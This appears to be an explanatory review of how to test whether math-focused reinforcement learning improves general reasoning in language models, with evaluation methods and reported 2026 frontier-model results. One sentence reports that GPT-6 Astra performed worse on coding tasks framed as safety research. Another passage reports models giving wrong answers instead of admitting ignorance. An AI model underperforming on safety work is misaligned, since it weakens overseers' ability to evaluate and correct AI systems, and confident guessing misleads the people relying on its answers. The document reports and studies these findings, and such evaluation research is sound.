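Testing for transfer requires tasks that need reasoning but differ from the training data. A benchmark's name is a poor guide to what it tests. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) rate each question on 18 scales, including logical reasoning, quantitative reasoning and several kinds of knowledge. For example, a puzzle about where someone will look for a marble that another person has moved might rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning.

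One study used a language model to rate which abilities 16,108 questions from 63 tasks required, and at what level. Many benchmarks didn't cover a good range of difficulty in the ability they were meant to test, or also required other abilities. Some questions were hard for reasons unrelated to reasoning. For example, getting ten simple sums right is harder than getting one right, but it doesn't take better reasoning. Among the 15 models tested, knowledge depended mostly on size, while models trained to write long chains of thought did better at logical and quantitative reasoning.

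A good set of tasks would include some that supply all the necessary facts, some that also require knowledge of the subject, and a test of simple recall. A model can't learn the capitals of countries from algebra, so if math tuning raises its score on capitals, the model has probably become better at giving answers.

Averaging the results can hide all this, especially if the average uses relative gains. A single task with a low starting score can then dominate the average, as it can in the Transferability Index. It is safer to report each task's result separately, in percentage points and with its uncertainty.

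A score far below chance is a reason to read the model's answers. On 200 questions with four options each, guessing gives about 25%, with a standard error of 3 points, so a score of 10% is too low to be bad luck. The grader may have been able to read only a fifth of the answers, and half of those were correct. If training makes 95% of the answers readable and half of those are still correct, the score rises to 47.5%, even though the readable answers are no more accurate than before.

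Researchers should therefore report the share of readable answers alongside the score. Hochlehnert and colleagues also recommend grading software that recognises equivalent answers in different forms. Neither measure fully solves the problem, since a model may be more likely to finish its answers to easy questions, and its accuracy on the readable answers can then be higher than it would have been on the whole test.

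### Checking the reasoning as well as the answer

Nwadike and colleagues argue that a correct answer alone is weak evidence of reasoning, because a model may have remembered it or used a shortcut. They rank an answer alone as the weakest evidence, an answer with visible but unchecked reasoning as stronger, and an answer with reasoning that someone has checked as the strongest.

They propose two measures for the checked steps. Let $v_{j,t}$ be 1 if step $t$ of solution $j$ is valid and 0 if it isn't, with $T_j$ steps in that solution and $N$ solutions in all. The step validity rate and the verified solution rate are

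$$\text{SVR}=\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^{N}\frac1{T_j}\sum_{t=1}^{T_j}v_{j,t},\qquad \text{VSR}=\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^{N}\prod_{t=1}^{T_j}v_{j,t}.$$

If a model writes two ten-step solutions, one flawless and one with a single false step, its step validity rate is 95% and its verified solution rate is 50%. A model could raise its step validity rate by adding trivial steps. The verified solution rate heavily penalizes long chains of thought, because one false start counts as a failure even if the model corrects it. Checking only the final write-up may be fairer for models that reason at length.

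Even when every step is valid, the model may have reached its answer in another way. To test this, a researcher can change a step and let the model continue from there. If the researcher changes the number of remaining remoras in the dolphin solution from twelve to ten, the answer should change from 20% to about 17%. A model that still answers 20% may not have used its written reasoning, or it may have corrected the error. The test is therefore harder to interpret for models trained to check their work.

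Nwadike and colleagues also recommend testing models with several limits on the length of their reasoning. A tuned model may do better only because it writes more. Comparing it with the base model at the same limit shows how much of its lead remains.

Programs can reliably check arithmetic, code and formal proofs, but ordinary written arguments need a judge. Language models are cheap judges, but they are often too lenient. In QEDBench, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro passed 38% of the proofs that experts had failed, and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick passed 75%. Suppose a judge accepts every sound proof and 38% of the flawed ones. If training raises the share of sound proofs from 50% to 60%, the share the judge accepts will rise only from 69% to 75%, understating the improvement by almost four points.

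Judges can also reward appearance. Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen 2.5 Max tended to give slightly higher scores to proofs with more mathematical typesetting, so a model that learned only to write neater proofs might seem to reason better. Experts avoid much of this problem, but QEDBench took them over 1,000 hours. A model could also produce a flawless proof from memory, so it is best to check its reasoning on new problems.

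### A worked example

In this invented example, a developer has used reinforcement learning on mathematics to train a model with 7 billion parameters. Its score on published competition problems has risen from 40% to 66%. To find out why, the developer takes these steps:

1. Train three copies with correct rewards and three with random rewards, using a different seed for each.
2. Use separate practice problems to find the prompt and settings that suit each model best.
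3. Give every model each test ten times, and estimate the uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the problems.
4. Record the share of readable answers as well as the share of correct ones.
5. Check the steps of the solutions to new problems with a program, and have a mathematician read a sample.

The table gives the resulting percentages, averaged over the three copies for each type of reward:

| Test | Base, original prompt | Base, best prompt | Random rewards | Correct rewards |
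|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 published competition problems | 40 | 52 | 54 | 66 |
| 300 new problems of the same kind | 36 | 47 | 47 | 59 |
| 300 altered problems that need a new method | 20 | 27 | 27 | 35 |
| 500 logic puzzles with all facts supplied | 22 | 35 | 34 | 42 |
| 400 science questions with four options | 12 | 38 | 37 | 40 |
| 400 recall questions | 30 | 41 | 41 | 41 |
| New problems solved with every step valid | 25 | 33 | 33 | 46 |

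On the published problems, a better prompt accounts for 12 of the 26 points gained, and random rewards produce two more. The remaining 12-point gain also appears on the new problems, so remembered answers can't explain it. Most of it remains on the altered problems, and fully valid solutions become more common, so the model isn't just guessing better.

The model's score on the logic puzzles is also 7 points higher than the base model's with its best prompt, with a 95% confidence interval of 3 to 11 points. This is evidence of transfer, but one kind of puzzle isn't enough to show better reasoning in general. In science, the original score was lower than random guessing would give because most answers were unreadable, and the final 2-point difference is too small to distinguish from chance. As expected, the recall scores show no further gain once the base model has a good prompt.

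Other patterns would have permitted different conclusions:

| Pattern of results | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| The gain disappears with more runs or more trained copies | There is no good evidence of improvement |
| The score rises on published problems but not on new ones | The model probably remembers the test or has adapted to it |
| Random rewards or a better prompt produce the same gain | Learning from correct answers wasn't necessary for the gain |
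| The gain appears on new problems but not on altered ones | The model applies familiar methods better, but there is no evidence that it adapts them |
| New mathematics scores rise but logic and science scores don't | The model is better at mathematics, with no evidence of transfer |
| Recall scores rise as much as logic scores | The model has probably become better at giving answers |
| Correct answers become more common but valid solutions don't | Guesses or shortcuts may explain the gain |
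| Scores rise on new mathematics and several unfamiliar reasoning tasks, beyond every control and with more valid solutions | Reasoning has improved across the kinds of task tested |

These tests require 176,000 answers from the eight models and prompts, about a sixth of the 1.1 million attempts that Huan and colleagues used for a single training run. The additional training runs would cost the developer far more than the tests, which is probably why few researchers repeat their training.

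## What the largest models add to the evidence

Most of the controlled experiments used open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. The strongest models of 2026 are much more capable, but their developers train them on many subjects at once and don't publish the mixture. Cheng and colleagues could train separate copies of a model on each subject and compare them before building the Guru mixture. Outsiders can only test the finished models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Those tests show how good a model can become at many things, but they provide much less evidence about which training was responsible.

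### Research mathematics

In July 2025, the research group Epoch AI released Tier 4 of its FrontierMath benchmark, a set of 50 math problems. Professors and postdoctoral researchers wrote most of them, each spending weeks turning their own research into a question with a checkable answer. The best model at the time scored about 5%. By September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6%, about one problem short of a perfect score, according to *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (henry, 2026), an article in the Chinese outlet QbitAI.

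Epoch AI had revised the test in the meantime, correcting 12 problems and removing seven. These changes explain little of the rise. At launch, all the models together had solved only three problems, and even with credit for all 12 corrected problems, they would have solved 15 of the remaining 43, or 35%. But OpenAI had found errors in FrontierMath while testing its models, so it had probably seen some of the problems. We can't rule out from the score alone that it adapted its training to them.

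Some evidence covers the reasoning as well as the answers. Jay Pantone, who wrote the last problem that no AI had solved, said that earlier models had looked for numerical shortcuts, while Astra's solution was close to his own.

New theorems are better evidence, because a model can't have memorized a proof that nobody had written. In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. In September, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. In November, Anthropic's model Claude and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the company, proved the Riemann hypothesis, and the community behind the proof-checking language Lean certified the proof.

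People contributed to some of this work. Alpöge guided the approach to the Riemann hypothesis until near the end. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the Navier–Stokes method after hearing of his unpublished work with Alpöge. OpenAI denies having seen that work.

The theorems also don't show whether reinforcement learning teaches new methods, since a large enough search might find methods that the base model already used very rarely. About 10,000 agents worked on the Navier–Stokes problem for 88 hours, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026).

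Companies also choose which successes to announce. FrontierMath Erdős avoids this by fixing the problems in advance. Burnham's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* describes 68 significant problems, all unsolved in August 2026, which a model must prove or disprove in Lean within a fixed budget. Astra solved two.

Errors are still a problem in proofs that no computer has checked. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), OpenAI released a large collection of mathematical results on October 6. The next day, it withdrew three of the manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others.

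### Games, freelance work and proteins

The models have also improved at tasks that look very different from mathematics. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based games without instructions, so a player must work out the rules and the goal by trying things. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 99.9% and used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. The model wrote out how each game worked as logical rules and invented a shorthand for planning its moves. Those habits could have come from training on mathematics and code.

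The 99.9% score depends on software that preserves the model's reasoning from one move to the next. With the standard software, which keeps only the notes the model chooses to write, the best score was 62.7%. At the same effort setting, scores with the two programs differed by 36 points. Anyone can play some of the games online, so OpenAI could also have trained Astra on similar games.

The Remote Labor Index consists of freelance projects that clients paid for, and measures how often an AI agent's work is at least as good as the professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 reached 41.3% in November 2026. In the same comparison, GPT-6 Astra scored about 21%, although it had solved nearly all of the problems in FrontierMath Tier 4.

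Protein design is the most surprising case, because biologists normally use specialised models for it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* describes general-purpose models that design proteins by reasoning and writing code. GPT-6.2 designed the shapes of small proteins meant to attach to five target proteins. Specialised models then generated the amino-acid sequences and selected which candidates to make.

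The company Onava made and tested 322 of the designs, and 35 (10.9%) attached to their targets. The original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialised model, reported 19%, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), though that figure comes from a separate experiment. oaoage's *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合* (2026) lists 18 successes for one target and only one for another.

GPT-6.2 also ranked the effects of mutations on a protein's stability better than GPT-5.6 did, but the models were weak at predicting a whole protein's shape from its sequence. OpenAI acknowledges that memorization may have affected some of the computer benchmarks. Memorization can't easily explain the laboratory results for new designs, but knowledge of biology must have contributed to them.

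### Better at one thing, worse at another

GPT-6 Astra improved unevenly on its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The FrontierMath scores below come from henry's article, and the rest come from Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026). Elo ratings are based on head-to-head comparisons, and on the usual scale, a model with an 80-point lead wins about 61% of them.

| Test | Change from Sol to Astra |
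|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | 83.0% to 97.6% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (hard questions in many subjects) | up 6 points |
| Coding Agent Index | up 2 points |
| AA-Briefcase (long office projects) | up about 80 Elo |
| GDPval-AA v2 (tasks from 44 occupations) | down about 80 Elo |
| Scientific programming, customer support, reading long documents | down 2 to 3 points each |
| Intelligence Index (overall) | 61 for both |

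If progress in mathematics carried over strongly to everything else, the overall score should have risen, but it didn't, and even programming for science got slightly worse. This is weak evidence against transfer, because OpenAI changed much more than the mathematics training, and the other changes could have cancelled out a benefit. Epoch AI's combined scores show a similar split. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives Astra a record 170 in mathematics but 164 in software engineering, behind Claude Fable 5.1 at 167.

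Success also varies within one line of work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) reported on the tasks that its researchers hand to AI agents. The agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, describes the code-writing tasks as complex, so the gap may reflect difficulty as much as subject. Still, a model trained on a great deal of code can fail at most of the tasks in one kind of programming.

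The agents' success rate on tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, and on four-to-eight-hour tasks from 13% to 35%. But researchers also changed which tasks they delegated, as The Rundown AI points out, so some of the improvement may come from researchers choosing tasks better. Some researchers still complained about the agents' research judgment. OpenAI's earlier report from September, also titled *Research acceleration*, adds that people had to intervene in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks.

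A low success rate doesn't always mean that a model lacks the skill. OpenAI found that Astra did worse on coding tasks when they were presented as safety research.

The leading models differ most in how often they guess. Artificial Analysis takes the questions a model fails to answer correctly on a test of factual knowledge and measures how often it gives a wrong answer instead of admitting that it doesn't know. The rate was 92% for Sol and 51% for Astra. In the firm's tests in October and November, it was 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. If two models each answered 60 of 100 questions correctly, a rate of 59% would mean about 24 wrong answers and a rate of 4% about two. All of these models reason well, so the differences probably have more to do with how developers reward admitting ignorance than with reasoning ability.

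### Does mathematics show what comes next?

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thinks other fields will soon follow mathematics. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier in the year, Patel would have put this at least most of a decade away.

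Patel starts from the speed of progress. In 2023, models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers. In 2025 they reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and in 2026 they solved the Navier–Stokes problem. Patel then argues that AI research resembles the kind of mathematics models are already best at. Much of the research consists of persistently trying many ideas and combining ideas from neighbouring fields, and an experiment shows whether a new training method works. As an example, Patel says researchers could have invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, two years earlier from existing ideas.

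The philosopher Toby Ord objects that there is very little evidence that AI can find profound new questions or fields of mathematics. Patel replies that AI solved a famous problem without that ability, and that AI research needs the ability less than mathematics does. Mathematicians want to understand why something is true, while an AI company mainly wants a method that works. In a later interview with the mathematics educator Grant Sanderson, Patel discussed how it can take a century to learn whether a new concept was good, which would make such concepts hard to reward in training.

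Some evidence also suggests that AI is already speeding up AI research. The evaluation organisation METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the acceleration. But the estimate doesn't come from a controlled experiment, and the gains may not carry over to research with less clear goals. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) also reports, based on METR's tests of public models, that the gains are becoming harder to measure.

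Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, expects slower progress. In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Erdil's main doubt is about a feedback loop in which AI improves AI without more computing power or much new data from the world. For the loop to produce a decade's progress in months, each improvement would have to make the next one easier to find, repeatedly, before the gains ran out. Erdil thinks there isn't enough evidence for this and gives it a 10 to 20% chance within three years. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. Daniel Kokotajlo, the other guest, puts the chance of the fast scenario above 50%.

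Neither forecast requires that training on mathematics make a model reason better about other subjects, such as law or medicine. Patel's argument about 2030 is that companies will get AI researchers because AI research, like mathematics, produces results they can check, and that those researchers will then build models that are better at everything else. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) also grants that current models lack basic learning abilities and are less productive as a result.

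### What an outsider can't see

A company can train a model directly on protein design, or on projects similar to the freelance work it wants the model to do. Without knowing the training mixture, an outsider can't tell whether the model's skill at a task came from practicing that task or transferred from other training. Comparing a new model with the previous one doesn't help much, because several parts of training can change at once. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, credits advances in pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment together.

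To separate the two, a laboratory could leave out one subject. It would start from one checkpoint and train one copy by reinforcement learning on every subject, and another on every subject except, say, biology, with the same total amount of training. If $s_0$ is the biology score before this training, $s_{\text{all}}$ the score with every subject and $s_{\text{rest}}$ the score without biology, the share of the gain that doesn't require biology training is

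$$\frac{s_{\text{rest}}-s_0}{s_{\text{all}}-s_0}.$$

Suppose a model's score rises from 20% to 40% after training on every subject. If it reaches 35% when biology is left out, three quarters of the gain came from other training. If it reaches only 22%, one tenth did. Most companies would publish only the finished model's score, which is 40% in both cases.

The laboratory would also have to check the remaining subjects for biology content, such as programming exercises that process genetic data, and apply the earlier controls for prompts and answer formats.

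No leading laboratory appears to have published such a comparison for its 2026 models. Outside evaluators can only partly make up for this. METR spent three months inside Anthropic, but it assessed the speed of research, and Anthropic redacted much of the evidence that METR found most informative.

Researchers don't yet know whether the share that transfers grows with the size of the model. To find out, a laboratory would have to run the same comparison at several sizes, including the largest. Running it only on a smaller model would take less compute, but it would repeat what researchers have already done with open models.
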